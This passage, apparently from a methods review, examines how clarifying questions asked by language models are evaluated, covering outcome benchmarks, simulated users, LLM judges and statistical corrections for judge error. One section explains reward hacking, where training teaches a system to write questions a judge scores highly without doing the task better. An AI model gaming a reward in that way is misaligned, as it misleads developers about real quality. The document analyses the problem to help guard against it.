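Toles and colleagues built a benchmark, HotpotQA-FLM, from trivia questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. They deleted one needed fact from each question and had a model ask for it. Flan-T5-Base, a small open model, played the user and replied with one sentence from a list that held the deleted fact, the other needed facts and about 39 irrelevant ones. Flan-T5-Base then answered the trivia question, and they scored its answer by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

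Their main result is *recovery*, the share of the lost score that the reply restores:

*recovery = 100 × (score with reply − score without) / (score with all facts − score without)*.

On 400 test items, the answering model scored 53.0 without the deleted fact and 71.7 with it. One of the researchers wrote the human questions.

| Source of the question | F1 with the reply | Recovery | Replies that gave the deleted fact |
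|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 68.8 | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.6 | 46.2% | 36.2% |
| Alexpaca (Llama 3 8B, trained for the task) | 60.3 | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Repeater (repeats the trivia question) | 58.5 | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 55.2 | 11.8% | 23.0% |

Toles and colleagues state that GPT-4o's questions recovered 48 percent as much information as human ones, but the table gives 55 percent (46.2 / 84.4). They seem to have calculated the lower figure from a different measure, exact matches, by dividing GPT-4o's result on all 7,404 items by the human result on 400.

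The Repeater's result matters more for interpreting the scores, because the Repeater recovers 29.6 percent without asking for anything new. This probably happens because the simulated user is biased toward sentences that share words with the question. Above that baseline, GPT-4o's questions achieved only 30 percent of the human gain (16.6 / 54.8). These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

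A rater could easily miss one of GPT-4o's failures. The task was to find when the president Roger Egeberg served under was in office, and the context already named the Nixon administration. GPT-4o asked which president Egeberg had served under, while the human question asked when Nixon was president. Both questions are clear, specific and on topic, but only the human one could obtain the missing dates.

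Individual outcomes were often uninformative here too, because a reply could improve the answer on only 28.5 percent of the test items. On the rest, the answering model either succeeded without the fact or failed even with it.

### Whether the judge's favourites improved search results

Siro and colleagues come closest to testing a judge against outcomes, because they have both GPT-4o's scores for clarifying questions and the results of searches that used the answers. They compared human-written questions with those from GPT-Baseline (the plain prompt) and GPT-Temp. A simulated user answered each question, and four search systems then looked for documents.

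The table shows nDCG@10, which rates the first ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. GPT-Baseline's usefulness score is calculated from the published gap between its score and GPT-Temp's.

| | Human-written | GPT-Baseline | GPT-Temp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's usefulness score, out of 10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| BM25, which matches words | 0.280 | 0.276 | 0.298 |
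| BERT ranker | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.498 |
| T5 retriever | 0.629 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Llama ranker | 0.622 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

GPT-Temp, the source the judge rated highest, gave the best search results in three of the four systems and tied for best in the other. But the judge's scores were poor predictors of how much search improved. The judge rated GPT-Temp 3.8 points above GPT-Baseline, and GPT-Baseline only about 0.4 points above the human-written questions. In three of the four systems, however, search improved more between the human-written questions and GPT-Baseline than between GPT-Baseline and GPT-Temp.

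A random ranking of three sources would put the best one first a third of the time, so this is modest support for the judge. Siro and colleagues do not report whether the higher-scored of two questions for the same query led to better results. That comparison would be a much stronger test.

They also report no results for searches with the query alone, so the figures don't show whether any of the questions helped. At least three of the systems received the text of the clarifying question along with the reply. Most of GPT-Temp's questions listed options, and those words could have improved the search whatever the user answered. Running the search with the question but no reply would separate the effect of the question's words from the effect of the reply.

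GPT-Temp's questions did less well on a second measure, mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. With the BERT ranker, they scored 0.214, against 0.230 for human-written questions. However, the published values are hard to trust. For BM25 with GPT-Temp, the first result was relevant 37.7 percent of the time. Each of those cases scores 1, so the mean should be at least 0.377, but the paper reports 0.199. Siro and colleagues may have used different definitions of relevance for the two measures.

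### When the reply changes the answer

*Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler outcome score for questions about images. Its system decides whether to ask for clarification, writes a question if needed, and then answers. In training, a clarifying question scores +0.5 if the reply changes the final answer and −0.3 if it doesn't.

The main dataset has 266 ambiguous items in which the image and the wording are clear, but the answer depends on something the image can't show, such as the country. To check the automatic evaluation, the paper's first authors looked at a reference question and the correct answer, then marked each clarifying question in a sample 0, 0.5 or 1 for how far it would resolve the ambiguity. The automatic evaluation matched their labels 84 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.66.

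Cao and colleagues give the sample only as 30 percent of the test set, which would be 12 of its 40 ambiguous items. With one question per item from each combination of three methods and three models, the total would be 108 questions. The 95 percent interval for agreement would then be about 76 to 90 percent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 108 questions concern only 12 items. The total is an estimate, since one of the published human averages, 0.712, can't be the mean of 12 marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers compared marks that take three values with a score that takes two.

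One of its examples shows how the score can reward the wrong question. A user driving in the left lane asks whether this is allowed. The missing detail is the country, but the trained system asks whether the road is one-way or two-way. When the simulated user replies that it is two-way, the system says driving in the left lane is not allowed, while a baseline that asked nothing said it was allowed.

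If the trained system would also have said yes without the reply, its question earns +0.5 for changing the answer, even though the new answer would be wrong for a user in Britain. Asking for that user's country would have confirmed the original yes and lost 0.3. The score therefore penalises a good question whenever the system's first guess is right.

Highly rated questions could often lead to wrong answers. On VizWiz, a set of ambiguous image questions, the clarifying questions from the trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 0.864 out of 1, but the system answered only 39.5 percent of the items correctly when it asked one for every item. If 0.864 is the share of replies that changed the answer, at least 46.9 percent of the clarifying questions led to a changed answer that was still wrong (86.4 − 39.5).

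Weak models may also change their answers in response to almost any extra text. On the main dataset, questions from the untrained InternVL3 2B received an average automatic score of 0.476, while the authors' marks averaged 0.104.

A better score would depend on whether the final answer became more accurate. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li and colleagues use a training reward that measures information gain towards the known correct answer. Under that reward, the question about the road would earn credit only if the reply made the correct answer more likely.

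### Labelling a question by what happens next

Training data can also use outcomes instead of immediate preferences. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that people who rate only the next reply have difficulty judging the value of a clarifying question. These raters may prefer a complete answer that assumes one interpretation of the request, because a question leaves the request unanswered at first.

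Zhang and colleagues start with factual questions for which several annotators have given different correct answers. They create one simulated user for each answer. Each user replies to the clarifying question, and the model then gives its final answer. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted:

*score = (number of users whose final answer is correct) / k*,

where *k* is the number of users. A direct answer receives the share of users for whom it is correct. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins because it takes less of the user's time.

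In the date example, there would be one day-first user and one month-first user. Converting the column as month-first satisfies one user and scores 0.5. Asking Question A lets the system satisfy both, so it scores 1. After Question B, the system still has to guess, so B also scores 0.5, and the tie is broken in favor of converting the column without asking. A rater who looked only at B's wording might have ranked B first.

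In tests with three small models, training on these labels gave F1 scores 4 to 5 percent higher than training on immediate preferences. Zhang and colleagues also report a 3 percent improvement in accuracy at deciding when to ask. They used simulated users for both the labels and the evaluation. They trained one simulator for the labels and used GPT-4 for the evaluation, partly so that the system would not learn to suit a single simulator. People could label questions by the same procedure, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

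### What a simulated user gets wrong

A simulated user that has the missing detail may reveal it without being specifically asked. The GPT-3.5 judge in HumanEvalComm did this when it answered a catch-all question on the user's behalf. If the simulated user answered Question C, "Could you give more details?", by saying that the dates are day-first, C would get the same outcome score as A.

As precautions, Zhang and colleagues instruct GPT-4 not to reply if the question doesn't address the ambiguity, and they discard any reply that contains the target answer. In the date example, the second rule would discard "It should be 2025-04-03" but keep "They're day-first", so it would not stop C from succeeding. The first rule would stop C only if GPT-4 applied it strictly.

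A simulated user may also answer questions that a person could not. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to ask questions about professional writing tasks. They gave a simulated user the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document, and hid both from the model. A question earned a reward of 1 if the simulated user would cite any hidden sentence in its reply, and 0 otherwise.

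This rewards questions for obtaining new information, but it also encourages questions that only a simulated user could answer. For a maths lesson plan, one of the trained model's questions was how to create a flexible framework that adapts to pupils' engagement during the lesson. A simulated user can look for a relevant sentence in the hidden procedure, but a real teacher might reply that they wanted help with exactly that.

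Finished documents scored 0.65 on average with the trained model's questions and 0.50 with the untrained model's. But Huang and colleagues drew the scoring checklist from the same hidden requirements that the simulated user could quote, so a question that got the simulated user to recite those requirements would reveal part of the checklist. Real users may not have their requirements written out so fully.

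Three human annotators also compared the trained model with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 30 pairs.

| What the annotators compared | Trained model preferred | Tie | o3-mini preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| Outlines written after the questions | 50% | 28% | 22% |

The trained model's lead was 42 points for the questions and 28 for the outlines. With only 30 pairs, the difference between those leads could be due to chance. The annotators also judged the questions on how inspiring they would be in a brainstorming session, rather than on whether they would obtain missing information. Still, the trained model kept a clear lead when people judged the resulting outlines instead of the questions.

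The simulated user in *Clarify or Answer* had a different weakness. GPT-4o invented a plausible reply from the image, with no record of the user's real situation. If the reply is that a photograph was taken in Greece, the final answer may be reasonable for Greece but wrong for a person who took the picture elsewhere.

These problems remain even when people approve the simulated replies. Crowd workers in the AGENT-CQ study rated the simulated reply better overall in 41.8 percent of comparisons and the human reply better in 39.9 percent. Yet when Siro and colleagues paired the same human-written questions with each kind of reply, the human replies gave better nDCG@10 in all four search systems. With BM25, the score was 0.296 with human replies and 0.280 with simulated ones.

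Recovery also depends on the model that simulates the user. With the same human-written questions in HotpotQA-FLM, it ranged from 63.8 percent with the smallest Flan-T5 to 92.9 percent with the largest. A question can therefore look poor because the simulator answered it badly.

### Outcomes depend on the model that uses the answer

Toles and colleagues also kept the questions and the simulated user the same and changed the model that answered the trivia question.

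| Answering model | F1 without the deleted fact | F1 with the reply | F1 with all facts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 53.0 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 76.6 | 80.1 | 62.0% |

The same human questions raised Flan-T5-Base's score by 15.8 points and GPT-4o's by 5.7. Toles and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o gained less because it has memorised much of Wikipedia and could often supply the deleted fact without asking. A weaker model may be unable to use the answer it gets. If it can't convert dates reliably, for example, it may produce a wrong column even after a perfect reply to Question A.

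Neither case shows that the question asked for the wrong information. An evaluator can reduce the problem by using several answering models and including only tasks that they complete correctly when given every detail. Using facts that no model could have memorised, such as the order in which a particular user writes dates, also makes the test fairer.

Outcome scoring also ignores the effort a question requires. When Alexpaca had to find out whether Arthur Conan Doyle or the novelist Penelope Lively was born first, it praised the "clever question", asked when Lively was born and then explained at length the reason for asking. The reply contained the missing fact, so the padding did not lower the score, although a person would have had to read it all.

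### When a judge's score becomes a training reward

A judge's errors can do more harm when its scores are used to train the system that asks the questions. In the method used by Cao and colleagues, the system writes several questions for the same request, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely:

*advantage of question i = reward of question i − average reward for that request*.

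Suppose a judge gives Question A a reward of 6 and Question B a reward of 8. The average is 7, so A has an advantage of −1 and B has +1, and training makes questions like B more common. The system learns to ask the detailed questions that the judge scores highly. If the score rises but the task isn't done any better, this is called reward hacking.

A judge that agrees closely with people on a system's questions before training may not agree with them on the questions the system writes afterward. In an extreme hypothetical case, people call 60 of 100 questions on target and the judge agrees on all but two, which it wrongly passes because they open with thanks and offer three options. Agreement is 98 percent and kappa is 0.96. If training then leads the system to write only off-target questions of that kind, the judge could pass all of them while people pass none.

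A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that the questions are improving. *Asking What Matters* reports that the average reward for questions about software issues rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 over 200 training steps, and presents this as learning to ask better questions. The trained model asked about error information in 26.4 percent of its questions, compared with 10.2 percent for GPT-5. The paper weights that category at 1.0 and implementation details at 0.6. This emphasis on errors helps users only if the weights reflect what programmers need.

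Alexpaca's results show that a reward can diverge from the outcome even when no judge rates style. Toles and colleagues trained the model on questions that had obtained the deleted fact. On the 400 test items, it obtained that fact 189 times to GPT-4o's 145, but improved the final answer only 72 times to GPT-4o's 80. They also tried selecting training questions by the improvement in the final answer, but this produced no statistically significant gain in recovery, possibly because that signal was too noisy. Huang and colleagues avoided rewarding the finished document for a similar reason. Evaluators thus have to choose between a clear signal that may differ slightly from the outcome they want and a more relevant one that is harder to learn from.

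Cao and colleagues used five rewards: the changed-answer score, GPT-4o's rating of how closely a question resembled a human-checked reference, and rewards for format, relevance and novelty. To guard against reward hacking, they treated the accuracy of the final answers as their main result. They also graded questions from before and after training.

| Model | Automatic score, before and after | Authors' marks, before and after |
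|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 0.476 → 0.685 | 0.104 → 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.518 → 0.768 | 0.376 → 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.571 → 0.810 | 0.500 → 0.876 |

The authors' marks rose along with the automatic score, which is evidence against serious reward hacking. This evidence is not independent, because the authors could see the reference questions and the training rewarded similarity to them. Human checks of the final answers showed a smaller improvement. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the share judged reasonable rose from 31.6 to 47.4 percent, which fits an increase from 6 to 9 out of only 19 answers.

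## Validating and correcting a judge with a small human sample

Once a developer has chosen a judge, a sample of human labels can show how often the judge is wrong and on which systems. The developer can then use the same labels to correct the judge's totals.

### Choosing and labelling the questions

The sample should include questions from every system in the comparison, because a judge can score one system too high and another too low. Thakur and colleagues found this with Gemma 2B, a small model that scored some of their trivia systems higher than people did and others much lower. A judge whose scores depend on length or tone could be just as uneven with clarifying questions.

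The sample also needs enough off-target questions. If 90 percent of a system's questions are on target, a random sample of 50 will contain about five that are not. If a judge catches four of those five, its true catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 36 to 97 percent.

At least two people should label each question without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's labels or the name of the system. A rater who knows that the judge passed Question B, about the new column's name, position and backup, may look for a reason to agree. With two raters, the evaluator can also measure how often people disagree and settle those cases by a rule fixed in advance, such as asking a third person. Raters may need practice. Han and colleagues ran a pilot of 350 tasks and required 80 percent accuracy before the main labelling.

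Developers often revise a judge's prompt until it matches some human labels. They then need to test it on different labeled questions, because the best prompt's score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true agreement of 80 percent with human labels and make unrelated errors. On the same 50 questions, the best of them will typically score about 90 percent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that systems that use language-model judges rarely keep the two sets of labels separate. For clarifying questions, the developer should split the data by request, so that two questions about the same column of dates are always in the same set.

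### How precise a small sample is

Suppose the judge matches the human labels on 42 of 50 test questions, or 84 percent. To calculate a 95 percent interval, an evaluator can add two matches and two mismatches to the counts, a standard adjustment for small samples that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapt in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

*p = (42 + 2) / (50 + 4) = 0.815*

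*interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 54) = 0.815 ± 0.104*.

The interval around the 84 percent agreement runs from about 71 to 92 percent, so the judge could be wrong about anywhere from one question in twelve to nearly three in ten. With 200 questions and the same agreement, the interval would be 78 to 88 percent.

Results for separate systems are less precise because each has fewer labels. If the judge matches people on 42 of 50 questions from one system and 35 of 50 from another, the difference is 14 points, give or take about 16, so the judge may be equally accurate on both.

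High agreement also does not make significance tests on the judge's raw scores reliable. In Arawjo's simulations, these tests too often found differences between systems where none existed. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of this error was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a very consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias towards one system can look statistically significant.

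### Correcting the judge's total

The correction uses two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of on-target questions that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of off-target questions that it fails. The judge's passes include correct ones and mistaken ones:

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*.

Solving for the true rate gives

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*.

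Suppose the judge labels 62 percent of a system's questions as on target, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected estimate of the true share is (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.60, or 53 percent. If 80 of 150 questions (53 percent) are on target, the judge passes 72 of them and 21 of the 70 that are off target, for a total of 93, or 62 percent.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. They show that a judge with these error rates overestimates true rates below 75 percent and underestimates those above it.

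The calculation depends on how the evaluator chose the questions to label. To find more misses, an evaluator might label 100 questions that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. Suppose people call 77 of the passes and 14 of the fails on target. Treating all 200 as one random sample gives a sensitivity of 77/91, or 0.85, and a specificity of 86/109, or 0.79. The corrected rate is then 64 percent, further from the true rate than the raw 62 percent.

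The judge fails only 38 percent of all questions, but the questions it fails make up half the sample, so a simple average over the sample gives them too much weight. Weighting the passed and failed questions by their real shares gives 0.62 × 0.77 + 0.38 × 0.14 = 0.53.

The corrected rate has its own sampling error, which comes from the judged questions and from the human labels. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

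*[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²*.

Here *p* is the observed rate over *n* judged questions, *θ* is the corrected rate, *q₁* is sensitivity and *q₀* is specificity. *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of questions that people labelled on-target and off-target. With 1,000 judged questions and 100 human labels of each kind, the estimate of 53 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Running the judge on a million more questions would reduce the margin only to about 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

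### Systems with different error rates

Evaluators can save labels by measuring sensitivity and specificity once and using them for every system. This is safe only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. In the earlier example of a terse and a wordy system, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, but its specificity was 0.90 for the terse system and 0.50 for the wordy one. Pooling the two systems' questions gives a specificity of 61/90, or 0.68.

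| | Terse system | Wordy system |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 50% |
| Judge's raw rate | 58% | 70% |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 45% | 65% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 60% | 50% |

The raw totals put the wrong system ahead by 12 points, and the pooled correction widens that lead to 21. The correction subtracts the same amount from both rates and divides both by the same positive number, here 0.58, so it cannot change which system is ahead. Dividing by a number below 1 widens the gap whether or not the right system is ahead.

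The same thing happened with real data in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two small models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known correct answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95 percent interval of 19.4 to 49.3.

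The judge's Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The shared correction seems to have used Qwen's figure, since 12.7 / 0.38 is about 33. Using separate error rates removed the false result but gave an estimate of −0.2 points with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies sampling error, so this method cannot give a useful estimate with a judge this poor.

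Checking whether the error rates differ between systems is sensible but may not detect the problem. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied and the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind, by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the judge. Fiedler advises evaluators to report each system's sensitivity, specificity and *J* with intervals, to state whether the systems shared error rates, and to make weaker claims when *J* is low.

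### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the total without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's rate on a large unlabelled set and subtracts the judge's average excess over people on a small labelled set:

*estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − human rate) on the labelled set*.

Suppose the judge passes 62 percent of 1,000 questions. On another 50 from the same system, it passes 34 (68 percent) and people pass 30 (60 percent). The judge's rate is 8 points higher than the human rate, so the corrected estimate of the human pass rate is 62 − 8 = 54 percent. This is below the 60 percent that people passed in the sample because the judge's higher pass rate there suggests that those 50 questions were better than usual.

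A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge's labels count:

*estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set)*.

PPI++ weights the judge's scores by a factor *λ*. Setting *λ* to 1 gives standard prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. PPI++ chooses the value that minimises the variance of the estimate, so a poor judge has less influence on the result.

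Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction. The table applies their formulas to the judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70, assuming a true rate of 53 percent and 1,000 questions without human labels.

| Method | 95% margin with 50 human labels | 95% margin with 200 human labels |
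|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±14 points | ±7 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±18 points | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±12 points | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | ±11 points | ±6 points |

The error-rate correction does worse here than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, although the correction came closer to matching the human-only average with the strongest judges. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for the correction to help.

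Even PPI++ reduces the margin only modestly in this example. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. This judge's squared correlation is 0.38, which falls between the two thresholds. Arawjo's software gives no result with fewer than 15 human labels.

Prediction-powered inference needs labelled questions that resemble the unlabelled ones, including in the share that are on target. Suppose the labels came from an older version of the system that was on target only 30 percent of the time. The judge would have passed 48 percent of those questions, an excess of 18 points, and subtracting 18 from 62 would give 44 percent instead of 53. The error-rate correction would still give 53 if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. *Prediction-Powered LLM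 Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method also assume the choice of what to label is fixed or random. An evaluator who uses earlier labels to decide what to label next needs a version designed for that.

An evaluator comparing systems needs human labels for each one. In Fiedler's biology comparison, with Mistral Large as the judge, PPI++ with separate labels for each system correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. The interval, 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true lead.

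### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Evaluators can also keep only the judge's labels that they expect to be right. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68 percent of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons, and a classifier predicted which of its labels people would agree with. Tavakoli and Zamani apply a similar idea to Bing's clarification panes and have a person label the panes where they don't expect the judge to be right.

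In their workflow, the four models each grade a pane and state their confidence as a percentage. The majority vote becomes the provisional grade. The workflow accepts that grade if the models' average confidence is high enough and the individual percentages are close together. Otherwise, the pane goes to a person.

Tavakoli and Zamani set the thresholds separately for each rating, using a random 10 percent of the panes. They looked for the least human effort that kept weighted kappa above their minimum of 0.7. For coverage, the average confidence had to reach 75 percent, with a standard deviation of no more than 12 points.

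The second threshold measures how much the models' confidence varies, not how much their grades vary. If three models gave a pane a 4 and the fourth gave it a 1, all with 90 percent confidence, the workflow would accept the 4 without review. Checking the spread of grades would catch that case.

The workflow reduced human effort by 24 to 45 percent and produced weighted kappas of 0.76 to 0.85, far above the models' unaided scores. Part of this agreement results from how Tavakoli and Zamani simulated human review. They inserted the existing crowd labels and then measured agreement with those same labels, so every reviewed pane matched perfectly. New reviewers would sometimes have disagreed with the original workers.

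Suppose the workflow gave random grades to the panes it accepted, drawn in the same proportions as the human grades. If those panes were otherwise typical, weighted kappa would equal the share of panes that people reviewed. People reviewed 74 percent of the panes for coverage, so kappa would still be about 0.74 with random grades on the rest.

Tavakoli and Zamani do not report agreement on the accepted panes alone, but their published counts allow an estimate. For coverage, 192 of the 1,034 final grades differed from the human label, and all 192 must have been accepted panes. The workflow accepted about 269 panes, so about 77 matched the human label. The last two columns below come from these calculations.

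| Rating | Human effort saved | Reported weighted kappa | Kappa with random accepted grades | Exact matches among accepted panes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 45% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 49% |
| Overall quality | 26% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 47% |
| Coverage | 26% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 29% |
| Diversity | 24% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 32% |
| Option order | 30% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 40% |

About three-quarters of the mismatches were off by one grade, so the accepted grades were closer to the human grades than the exact-match rate suggests. But the filter did not reliably select panes that the models could grade well. On coverage and diversity, GPT-4o alone matched the human grades on 35 to 36 percent of all panes, a higher rate than the workflow achieved on the panes it accepted.

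The estimates assume that the savings apply to all 1,034 panes, as parts of the paper indicate. Elsewhere, Tavakoli and Zamani say they calculated the savings on the 90 percent of panes left after setting the thresholds. If so, the exact matches would be only 21 to 43 percent, and the overall saving would be 22 to 41 percent after counting the panes labelled to set the thresholds.

Evaluators who use this workflow for clarifying questions should have people label a random sample of the accepted questions without showing them the accepted labels, and should report agreement on that sample separately.
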